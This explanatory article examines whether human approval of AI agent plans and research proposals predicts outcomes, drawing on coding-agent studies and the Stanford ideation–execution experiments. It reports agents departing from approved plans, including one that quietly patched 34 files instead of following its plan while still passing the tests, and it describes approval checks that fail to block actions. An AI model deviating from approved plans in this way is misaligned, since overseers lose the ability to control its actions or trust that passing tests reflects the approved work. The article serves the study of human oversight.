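# How well human approval of AI plans before execution predicts the outcomes

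## What approval of a plan can predict, and how to measure it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, for example to open files or run commands, and decides for itself what to do next. People who give work to such agents often have the agent describe its plan first and let it proceed only if a person approves. Some training methods use the same kind of judgment as a score, rewarding a model for plans that a person approves. People who rely on approval in either way assume that a judgment of the plan helps predict what will happen when the agent carries it out. Most of the methods for measuring how well it does so come from older fields, such as lending and bail, in which people also had to say yes or no before they could know the outcome.

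Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes how plan mode works in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source. It then asks the user how to proceed. The user can tell it to keep planning or approve the plan, at which point it starts editing. A user who approves can either check each edit by hand or let the agent run in "auto mode", where a second model screens its actions instead.

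In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) followed plans of this kind through execution. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager, and revised each plan until they believed an agent could implement it reliably on its own. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans unattended. One developer was planning a trash folder from which users could restore deleted bookmarks, and asked the agent to restructure the code to avoid changing 83 places one by one. The first step in the accepted plan was to build a shared module for reading bookmarks. The agent built the module but connected only one of the places to it, and patched the others individually across 34 files. The result still passed every test the researchers had written for the feature.

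A plan is an AI system's description of the steps it intends to take, given before it takes them. A research proposal counts as a plan. The overseer is the person who judges the plan, with or without tools. Approval is the overseer's judgment, before execution, that the plan should go ahead, and it can be a yes or no or a score. The outcome is the result of the system carrying out the plan. Someone has to measure the outcome separately from the approval, because otherwise comparing the two is circular.

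Whether an approval counts as correct depends on which outcome is measured. The developer with the trash folder approved a plan whose result passed the feature's tests but did not meet the developer's own condition for approval. All 32 implementations passed all the tests, as did 16 more that the researchers ran without a plan. Since no attempt failed, the tests alone could not show how well the overseers' approval predicted outcomes.

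### Four links between a yes and a good result

Acceptance, as Felder and colleagues put it, "does not certify the plan or predict the code". For a yes to lead to a good result by way of the plan, four things have to hold:

1. Reading: the overseer forms a correct picture of what the agent proposes.
2. Merit: a plan that the overseer judges good is good, so that faithful execution could be expected to reach the goal.
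3. Adherence: the agent does what the plan describes.
4. World: the surroundings (other software, other people, nature) behave as the plan assumes.

If each of these four conditions held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, all four would hold together about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The success rate could still be higher, because a task can succeed even when a condition fails. For example, an agent may abandon a poor plan halfway and still complete the task.

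Practitioners readily admit to approving plans without reading them carefully. Before building their system, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who use coding agents at work. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them without reading. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or meant to inspect the code anyway. One said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". These are recollections from a small group recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they show that the habit exists but not how it affects outcomes.

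An experiment can isolate how well overseers judge plans by using plans whose correctness is already known and which nobody needs to execute. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. The plans contained all the information needed to check them, so a wrong judgment could only come from how the participant read and checked the plan. The language model's plans were correct half the time, and participants judged 76% of them correctly (1.52 out of every two), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Real plans seldom contain everything needed to judge them, but real overseers usually know more about their field than these participants knew about the robot task.

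A plan can fail on merit even when the overseer has understood every line. An engineer in the Felder interviews described a plan that overlooked a network constraint, documented deep in another team's wiki, which made the proposed dependency impossible. Another engineer said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Whether such a failure counts as one of merit or of world depends on how hard we expect the overseer to look, so the border between them will never be sharp. Forecasting studies, in which experts predict the result of an experiment whose design is already fixed, test merit and world together, because there is little doubt about what the experimenters will do.

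To test adherence, researchers compare the plan with the agent's recorded actions. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that developers had written into accepted plans and that could be checked against the code, the tests or the log. The agents followed 42 of them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standing instructions prescribed a workflow of four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of prescribed phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a fraction that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. For an agent that finds the code, patches it and stops, the fractions are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the compliance score is 0.63.

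That score was clearly related to success in only two of the four models, which followed the workflow more closely on the bugs they fixed than on those they did not. For the other two, the difference could have been due to chance, and one, GPT-5 mini, leaned the opposite way, apparently because it skipped steps on easy bugs and kept to the workflow on hard ones. The agent fixed some bugs only after the researchers removed the workflow. It had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, as instructed, and then kept trying to satisfy that test without making progress. So adherence raises the chance of success only to the extent that the plan is good. The study's figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent departs from an approved plan, because its models are no longer among the most capable and its workflow came from the tool's designers rather than from the agent with a person's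 approval. However, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), on the instruction files that developers leave in a project for coding agents, describes adherence as measurable and still imperfect even in state-of-the-art models.

To test whether approval predicts outcomes, a study must follow plans from judgment through execution. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users edit a model's step-by-step plan before the agent turned each main step into an action. This design comes closest to measuring what an approver wants to know. However, a bad result does not show whether the plan was flawed or the agent carried it out badly, unless the researchers also check the plan and the log.

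All of this assumes that approval has some effect on what the agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that cannot change the action that follows. It recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to the final change, deliberately introducing the failures that the step is supposed to stop, and checking that a rejection blocks every path to the action and that a modified action needs new approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit.

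### The two-by-two table

Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 60 of which would succeed if it carried them all out. The base rate is then 60%. The overseer approves 90% of the plans that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 54 | 32 | 86 | 63% |
| Rejected | 6 | 8 | 14 | 43% |
| All plans | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

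Of the approved plans, 63% succeed, compared with 60% if the overseer had approved every plan unread. The review raises the success rate by three percentage points but also turns away six good plans. Its catch rate, the share of bad plans that the overseer rejects, is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

The general formula follows from the table. Write $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the share of good plans that the overseer approves and $f$ for the share of bad plans that the overseer approves. Then

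$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The effect of an overseer's answer is easier to calculate using odds. Approval multiplies the odds of success by $h/f$, here 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so odds of 60 to 40 become 67.5 to 40. Rejection multiplies them by $(1-h)/(1-f)$, here 0.1/0.2, which halves them. A lenient overseer's rare rejections are therefore more informative than their routine approvals, which barely change the odds.

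The ratio $h/f$ belongs to the overseer, whereas the success rate among approved plans belongs mostly to the agent. Here is the same overseer with three agents of different quality:

| Base rate | Success among approved plans | Success among rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 60% | 63% | 43% |
| 95% | 96% | 90% |

A team with a very good agent could report that 96% of its approved plans worked out, even if its overseer approved four out of five bad plans. Approval rates are even weaker evidence that approval predicts outcomes. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans they saw from a coding system called HULA, but this could be because the plans were good or because the engineers were lenient.

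Measuring approval therefore requires two rates, one for good plans and one for bad. The gripper experiment gives a rough illustration. One of its planners was a conventional search program that was always right, and participants approved 88% of its plans. If they approved the language model's good plans equally often, their overall score of 76% implies that they caught about 64% of the bad ones. Chen and colleagues do not report that split, and people may have treated the two planners' plans differently. But the rate for bad plans matters more than the overall score to somebody relying on the check.

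Either rate alone is easy to game. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the point about tests of how well people check AI work: a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards suspicion, so it must also contain true and surprising statements that they ought to leave alone. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around such yes-or-no tasks, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity,

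$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the overseer in the example $d'$ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, and zero would mean no ability to tell good from bad. An overseer with exactly the same sensitivity but a stricter habit might approve 67% of the good plans and 50% of the bad. The catch rate would jump from 20% to 50% without any gain in discernment. (With few cases, an observed rate of 0 or 1 makes $d'$ infinite. The usual repair is to add one half to the count of approvals and one to the number of plans.)

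*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same pair of rates to people who accept or reject an AI system's recommendation, but counts only the cases in which the person had first reached a different answer. This refinement is worth copying, because accepting advice that matches one's own answer shows little about how one judges advice. Few people who approve plans write down what they would have done themselves, so it is hard to tell later whether they judged the plan or already agreed with it.

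The correlation between approval and success summarizes the whole table in one number between −1 and 1. In the example, it is 0.14 when approval and success are each coded as 0 or 1. If the overseer gives scores instead of a yes or no, the ordinary correlation between score and outcome can be used the same way.

Calibration is a separate measure, and it requires the overseer to state probabilities. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in a review of research on decisions, describe it as the degree to which probability judgments match observed frequencies. If an overseer is well calibrated, about 70% of the plans they give a 70% chance should succeed. An overseer who said "60%" of every plan in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help in choosing between the plans. Good calibration with a low correlation is still a decent result, because the overseer at least knows how weakly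 their judgment predicts the outcome.

### Plans that nobody carries out

The table depends on knowing what the 14 rejected plans would have done. Usually nobody knows this, because the agent never carries out a rejected plan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant on bail.

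D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into the problem at a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right, but it had no such record for loans the officer had refused and the model would have granted. A bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongly refused loan hurts the applicant, and nobody has data on that loss.

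Without the outcomes of the rejected plans, the worked example has 54 successes and 32 failures among approved plans, plus 14 unknowns. If all 14 would have failed, the base rate is 54%, the overseer approved every good plan, and the catch rate is 14 out of 46, or 30%. If all 14 would have succeeded, the base rate is 68%, the catch rate is zero, and the overseer approved 100% of the bad plans but only 79% of the good ones, which is worse than chance. The record of approved plans is equally consistent with both cases, so it can't show even whether approved plans were more or less likely to succeed than rejected ones.

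The overseer's own experience has the same gap. Overseers see the problems caused by bad plans they approved, but they don't find out which rejected plans would have worked, so nothing in their daily work corrects them if they are too strict.

The direct remedy is to carry out some rejected plans anyway, picked at random, in a sandbox or wherever failure would do little harm. Researchers can also carry out proposals whatever their rating, as one experiment did with research ideas. Where that is too dangerous, randomisation can still help with the narrower question of how two ways of reviewing plans compare. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), randomly assign AI recommendations to human decision-makers, case by case, and compare the decisions made with and without them. The same method works for plan review. An overseer errs by approving a bad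 plan or rejecting a good one, and the number of good plans rejected equals all good plans minus the good ones approved. Random assignment gives both ways of reviewing the same expected number of good plans, so that unknown number cancels when researchers subtract one's errors from the other's.

Suppose reviewers approve 54 good and 32 bad plans out of every hundred with an old review form, and 50 good and 20 bad with a new one. The new form lets through 12 fewer bad plans but rejects 4 more good ones, a net gain of 8 correct decisions per hundred. Calculating this gain doesn't require knowing what any rejected plan would have done. The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though they can be weighted differently. It also assumes, as D'Amour explains, that the outcome may depend on the decision but not on how the decision was made. Plan review can break this assumption because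 overseers often rewrite a plan before they approve it. If a new form prompts better revisions, it changes the plans themselves as well as which ones are approved, and the measured gain combines both effects.

### Noisy ratings

Two overseers who score the same plan will differ, and one overseer will differ from one day to the next. Outcomes are noisy as well: a second run of the same plan may go another way. Random error of either kind shrinks the observed correlation. In the standard formula, known as attenuation,

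$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{rating}}\;\rho_{\text{outcome}}},$$

each $\rho$ is a reliability, the correlation that one would find between two independent measurements of the same thing. Suppose the noise-free correlation is 0.5, two overseers' scores correlate at 0.5 and two runs of the same plan at 0.8. The study will then find about 0.32.

Researchers sometimes run the formula backwards and report a correlation corrected for noise. Correcting for noise in the outcome is reasonable if the approver wants to know a plan's typical result rather than the result of one run. Correcting for noise in the ratings gives the correlation for an overseer who rates without noise, which no real overseer does. Anyone relying on one person's single score should therefore use the lower, uncorrected figure. The corrected figure indicates what a panel might achieve. With the same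 reliabilities, averaging the ratings of four independent overseers raises the reliability of the rating from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.32 to 0.40.

Including only approved plans in a study shrinks the correlation a second time, because the overseer has already removed the plans with low scores and the remaining scores vary little. An overseer can therefore sort the full set of plans quite well even when the correlation among approved plans is weak.

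### The best of many plans

An agent can easily write ten plans, but the one with the highest rating will tend to turn out worse than its rating predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth exactly zero, each estimated with an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, which is entirely error, because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated by chance. In a correction to the paper's simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart.

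If plan ratings and outcomes are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both are normal with correlation $r$, then a plan with rating $x$ has an expected outcome of $r x$. The highest-rated of $n$ plans has an expected outcome of $r\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent ratings.

| Plans compared | Expected rating of the top pick | Expected outcome, r = 0.1 | Expected outcome, r = 0.5 |
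|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

An overseer who picks the highest-rated of ten plans and takes its rating at face value expects a result 1.54 standard deviations above average. The result will average only 0.15 standard deviations above if the correlation between ratings and outcomes is 0.1, or 0.77 if it is 0.5. This is still better than picking a plan at random. Starting from ten plans and a correlation of 0.1, raising the correlation to 0.2 improves the expected result more (to 0.31) than rating a hundred plans instead (0.25). The formula also assumes that ratings track outcomes as well at the top of the range as in the middle, which is doubtful if the plans' author was aiming for high ratings.

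The usual remedy is to pull each rating towards the average before acting on it, and to pull less reliable ratings further. Smith and Winkler do this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates each option together with the group it comes from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that an article published a year after theirs reached much the same solution independently of that name. If all ratings are equally reliable, the correction keeps the same plan on top but lowers its expected value, which may be enough to decide that no plan is worth running. If reliability varies, the correction can change which plan comes out on top. An overseer should therefore often choose a sound plan in a familiar field over one that looks excellent in a field they barely know.

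### What an approver should record

An approval log with a name, a date and a yes supports none of the calculations above. To learn their own accuracy, approvers need to keep the following for each plan, rejected ones included:

- the exact text they judged, with any changes they asked for, since the plan that goes ahead is often not the plan that first came in;
- the decision, and beside it a probability of success written down before execution;
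- what will count as success, fixed in advance, and who or what will check it;
- how many rival plans they compared;
- for each important commitment in an approved plan, whether the agent followed it, did not follow it, or left no evidence either way;
- the outcome and, after a failure, which of the four links broke.

Two additional measurements take more effort but provide information that nothing else can. Carrying out a random sample of the rejected plans, where that is safe, shows how rejected plans turn out, which is the missing row of the table. Having a second overseer independently score some of the plans makes it possible to estimate how reliable the scores are.

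In the worked example, the gap between approved and rejected plans is 20 points, but with only 14 rejections its standard error is about 14 points. It would therefore take about four hundred plans with complete outcomes, rather than a hundred, to reliably distinguish this overseer from one who approves at random. A quicker way to estimate the catch rate is to mix plans with known faults in with the real ones, much as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes for the approval machinery. Forty such plans would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 20% to within about 12 points either way. They test only reading and merit, and only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

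## Judging research proposals before the experiments are run

A research proposal may take months to carry out, so its reviewers seldom learn whether they judged it well. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University followed a set of proposals from review to completion in two linked studies. In the rating study, experts scored ideas written by other researchers and by a language model. In the execution study, another group of researchers carried out some of those ideas, and a new panel scored the results. Here, the first panel's scores represent human approval of a plan, and the second panel's scores represent its outcome.

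### What the experts approved of

For the rating study in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. Each had ten days to write one idea for a new prompting method, a way to get better answers from a language model by changing the instructions rather than retraining it. They chose from seven topics, such as bias, coding and factual accuracy, and the model wrote an idea on each researcher's chosen topic. Everyone filled in the same template, with sections for a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan.

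Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 were distinct, and the model compared these in pairs to find the best. Si picked a second set of 49 by hand from the same pool. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and in a small check, experts did no better than guessing at telling AI ideas from human ones.

Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. They scored the AI ideas well above the human ones for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale), and this difference held whether the researchers analyzed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The AI ideas scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13) and overall (4.85 against 4.68) and slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but chance could explain those gaps. The human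 ideas were probably not the writers' best, since most of the writers came up with their ideas on the spot, and on average they ranked them around the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers thus approved of ideas largely for being interesting and gave little weight to whether anyone could carry them out. More novel ideas were rated only slightly less feasible, with Si and colleagues reporting a correlation of −0.07 between the two. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) replots the same ratings and describes this slight relationship as a trade-off.

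The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of complete papers at two large machine-learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time.

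The 56.1% agreement rate limits how well the scores could predict anything. If scores follow a normal curve, and agreeing means putting an idea on the same side of the middle, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the two halves of the reviewers. The combined score from all of an idea's reviewers would then have a reliability of about 0.21. By the attenuation formula, that score could correlate with outcomes at no more than about 0.46, the square root of 0.21, however sound the reviewers' judgment. By the same rough arithmetic, raising the reliability above 0.5 would take about a dozen reviewers per idea, instead of the two to four in the study.

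### What happened when people carried the ideas out

For the execution study in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked researchers for their preferred topics and assigned each an idea at random, without revealing its source. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI one. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper, and each spent about 100 hours on the work. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method itself. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the sources of the ideas, then read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

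The table gives average scores per idea on the four measures that both panels used. The last two columns give p-values, corrected for testing several measures at once. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved.

| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Difference between the two changes | p, difference between changes | p, scores after execution |
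|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 | 0.266 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 | 0.175 |

On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 6 meant just good enough for a major conference, 4 meant "ok but not good enough" and 3 meant a clear rejection. The AI ideas' overall scores thus fell from slightly below the threshold for acceptance to well below it. For effectiveness, 6 meant noticeable gains over existing methods on some tests and 3 meant hardly any gain. The human ideas' scores stayed about the same on three measures, but their overall score fell by 0.63.

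Scores fell clearly further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, but the study cannot establish that the AI ideas ended up worse. Si and colleagues attribute this contrast to the design, saying that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation between strong and weak ideas. That works only if ideas that scored well earlier also tend to score well later. In this study the earlier and later scores were almost unrelated, so subtracting one from the other added noise instead of removing it.

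The difference in falls is significant because it is much larger than the final gap. It is the AI ideas' lead before execution plus their deficit afterwards, which for the overall score is 0.79 + 0.56 = 1.35. If ideas' average scores have a standard deviation of about one point at each stage, then with 19 and 24 ideas the standard error is about 0.31 for the final gap and about 0.43 for the difference in falls. The final gap is therefore 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of two, while the difference in falls is 3.1 standard errors from zero.

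So the firm result is that the first panel of reviewers expected too much of the AI ideas compared with the human ones. Si and colleagues also ran a test that counts all 181 reviews as independent, and in that test the human ideas end up scoring significantly higher on everything except novelty. However, four or five reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about how good human ideas are, so the test that counts each idea once deserves more trust.

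Some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may be due to chance in which ideas were carried out. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, whereas the full sets of AI ideas in the rating study averaged 5.48 (the model's picks) and 5.57 (Si's picks). The 19 human ideas started a little below their full set, at 4.83 against 5.10. When ratings are noisy, a group that scored above or below its full set tends to move back toward that set's average when rated again. Starting from the full sets' averages instead shrinks the difference between the AI and human falls from 1.83 to about 1.0 or 1.1 on effectiveness, and from 1.35 to between 0.7 and 1.2 on the overall score. This is a severe correction, because it treats each group's whole deviation from its full set as luck. The AI ideas still fall more, but the smaller of these differences might not be statistically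 significant.

### Did the better-rated ideas do better?

Reviewers could have overrated every AI idea by the same two points and still ranked the ideas perfectly. Someone choosing among plans needs to know how accurate the ranking is, so the useful figure is the correlation between ideas' scores before and after execution. Si and colleagues report these correlations in an appendix, separately for AI and human ideas, but without a margin of error.

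The standard way to work one out is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation $r$ into $z = \tanh^{-1}(r)$, whose standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ ideas. For the overall score of the AI ideas, $r$ is −0.092 and $z$ is almost the same. With 24 ideas the standard error is 0.218, so a 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.34 in $z$, or from −0.48 to 0.32 once converted back. Here are all eight correlations with intervals calculated in this way:

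| Measure | AI ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 (−0.42 to 0.39) | −0.08 (−0.52 to 0.38) |
| Excitement | −0.32 (−0.64 to 0.09) | 0.21 (−0.27 to 0.60) |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.54) | 0.02 (−0.44 to 0.47) |
| Overall | −0.09 (−0.48 to 0.32) | 0.16 (−0.32 to 0.57) |

Every interval includes zero, and all but one also include moderate positive correlations of 0.3 or more. The exception is excitement about AI ideas, where more exciting proposals tended to produce less exciting papers, though this could be chance. Combining the two groups for the overall score gives a correlation of 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a weak one.

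These intervals are wide enough to include very different results for an approver. If the correlation for human ideas is at the top of its interval, picking the best-rated of ten would give a result almost 0.9 standard deviations above average, but if it is at the bottom, picking one at random would be better. A study would need about 85 finished projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. At 100 hours per project, that is about 8,500 hours of expert work.

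Predicting outcomes is harder than either column suggests for reviewers who do not know whether an idea came from a human or an AI. They judge both kinds together, and in this study the group that scored higher before the experiments scored lower afterwards. If scores again vary by about one point within each group, the correlation between the before and after scores across all 43 ideas is roughly −0.08.

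### Why the AI ideas lost so much

Si and colleagues first checked whether the executors had damaged the ideas by changing them. They examined every change by hand and found an average of 2.9 per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea, all to details of the experiments. The final reviewers also rated how closely each paper followed the original outline, and gave the two groups almost the same marks (6.48 and 6.42 out of ten). Plan adherence therefore cannot explain why one group's scores fell further.

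The kinds of changes differed more between AI and human ideas. Executors changed the dataset in 18 AI ideas and 11 human ones, and changed how success was measured in 13 AI ideas and 5 human ones. One AI idea called for a dataset of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. Another proposed two datasets that lacked the social information about speakers its experiment needed. A reviewer could have found these faults before the experiments were run by looking up the datasets.

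Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ones, called for human evaluation that the executors replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of the six had a model adopt the speech of different social groups, and planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the answers. A reviewer in the rating study had praised this as possibly "a major contribution of this work". The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the answers had improved. The six ideas do not account for the result, however. Without them, the average fall in the overall score of the AI ideas is 2.01 instead of 1.98.

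Si and colleagues sorted the points in both panels' comments into ten categories and found that the first panel had often scored ideas assuming they would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", one reviewer wrote about an AI idea for reducing social bias through analogies, while adding that the method might well prove ineffective. The finished project scored 4.0. The second panel almost always discussed the measured performance, and it raised missing comparisons, weak experimental design and high computing costs far more often than the first panel did.

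This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The second panel had results to read and a form with questions about them, so it was bound to discuss them more. The first panel also treated effectiveness as important, since its overall scores correlated with expected effectiveness at 0.64, nearly the same as the 0.65 correlation between overall and effectiveness scores after execution. The effectiveness scores of the AI ideas fell by two points after execution, while the average estimate for the human ideas was accurate (4.83 before, 4.78 after). If reviewers assume that ideas will succeed, we still need to explain why that inflated the scores of only the AI ideas.

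One possible reason is that the AI ideas had been selected for how good they looked on paper. The model, or Si, had picked them from about 200 candidates per topic, whereas the human writers submitted one idea each. Such selection favours whatever impresses a reader, including promises that can't be kept. Reviewers' comments in the rating study fit this account. They described AI ideas as vague about implementation, reliant on unrealistic assumptions and poorly thought out on datasets, and some human ideas as unexciting but likely to work. One wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." Some of these reviewers had therefore noticed the right faults, but feasibility counted for so little that the faults barely changed the overall score. Neither study tested whether selection was the cause.

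### How much weight the result can bear

The execution study used reviewers' opinions as its outcome and did not count citations or check whether the methods were later adopted. The effectiveness score comes closest to a measured outcome, because the form asked reviewers to judge from the reported experiments whether the method beat competing methods. The AI ideas lost 1.88 points on it. The low correlations between scores before and after execution are more surprising because both sets of scores are opinions. The two panels came from the same research community and had several members in common, so any taste they shared should have pushed the scores closer together.

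However, the second panel had different members, a slightly different form and much more to read. If it was simply stricter, it would have lowered the scores of both kinds of ideas equally, and the difference between the two falls would be unchanged. That is the best argument for relying on that comparison. The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed steady, which suggests that any extra strictness was small on those measures, though it may explain part of the human ideas' lower overall score. Changing the panel also adds noise to the correlations.

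Another weakness is that 66 people started and 43 finished. According to Si and colleagues, all but one of the others left for personal reasons. The researchers excluded the remaining person's idea because it was so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing the method. But for someone approving plans, an idea that nobody can carry out counts as a failure. The people who carried out human ideas also worked longer, 113 hours on average against 94 for AI ideas, which may have helped their papers a little.

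All the ideas concerned prompting methods, and the researchers had asked for projects that one person could finish in three months. That limit removed plainly impossible ideas, which are the easiest for a reviewer to catch. It may also be unusually hard to predict whether a new prompt will beat an old one, since the result depends on quirks of the model. Reviewers might do better in fields where theory constrains the result, and worse where projects run for years.

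Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, so the two-point fall is weak evidence about the ideas a current system would propose. Some evidence exists on newer models, but nobody carried out their ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) gave nine models the background literature of 11,683 published papers and compared their ideas with those in the papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. But the best of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was as specific as the human authors about the obstacle its ideas were meant to remove (2.60 against 2.56, scored by another model from 0 to 3). The vagueness that bothered reviewers in 2024 may have faded while the narrow range of ideas remained.

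A better model would not necessarily make reviewers better at telling its good ideas from its bad ones. Claude played no part in the human ideas, yet their correlation of 0.16 is about as low and just as uncertain as the one for AI ideas. If newer models write proposals without the obvious faults, reviewers will have fewer clues for judging them.

### Replications and other sciences

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but no one seems to have published a replication in which people carry out the ideas. The cost is an obvious deterrent. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, lists the ways to assess ideas before results exist: expert judgment, comparison with published ideas, searches of earlier work, and reports that set out the evidence for a proposal. *HARPA* (2025) is closer to a replication, because experts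 rated proposals that an automated agent then carried out, but it mainly compares two systems for generating ideas.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared two versions of each of 26 early research ideas, one that its original authors later carried out and an untested rewrite that a model had produced in one go. Another model, reading only the text, rated the rewrite better overall in 10 pairs and the original authors' version better in 13, with 3 undecided. It rated the rewrite more feasible in 16 pairs and the original authors' version more feasible in 8. The judge was not human and the sample is small, but the result fits the Stanford finding that a proposal's text gives little sign of how it will fare in practice.

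In other sciences, there is more evidence about how experts judge AI proposals than about how those proposals turn out. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists who had recently published papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated from the puzzles in those papers. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable answers. When they rated their willingness to pursue a hypothesis, its probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty or feasibility (coefficients of 0.31, 0.12 and 0.13). The Stanford reviewers had given the most weight to novelty and excitement. The fields differ, so the comparison is loose, but people may think harder about whether a hypothesis is likely to be true when they are deciding how to spend their own time.

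Bao and colleagues also found that factors with little connection to merit influenced approval. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Those with more citations were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, although they rated the hypotheses no lower. A reviewer's decision to approve a proposal can therefore differ from their rating of it, which is a reason to record both. The scientists did not test the hypotheses, so the survey cannot show whose preferences were right.

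Experts disagree about plans in medical research too. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written plans for finding markers of lung cancer in gene-activity data. Their agreement on overall quality was negative on the usual scale, meaning that two ratings of the same plan differed at least as much as ratings of different plans. Scores this inconsistent can predict almost nothing about any outcome. The rating form and the raters' lack of training may partly explain the disagreement.

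*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos, an autonomous research system, and two failed. One of the failures concerned a set of 12 genes that was supposed to predict survival in prostate cancer. Random sets rich in cell-division genes also predict survival, so the 12 genes probably reflected only how fast the tumour was growing.

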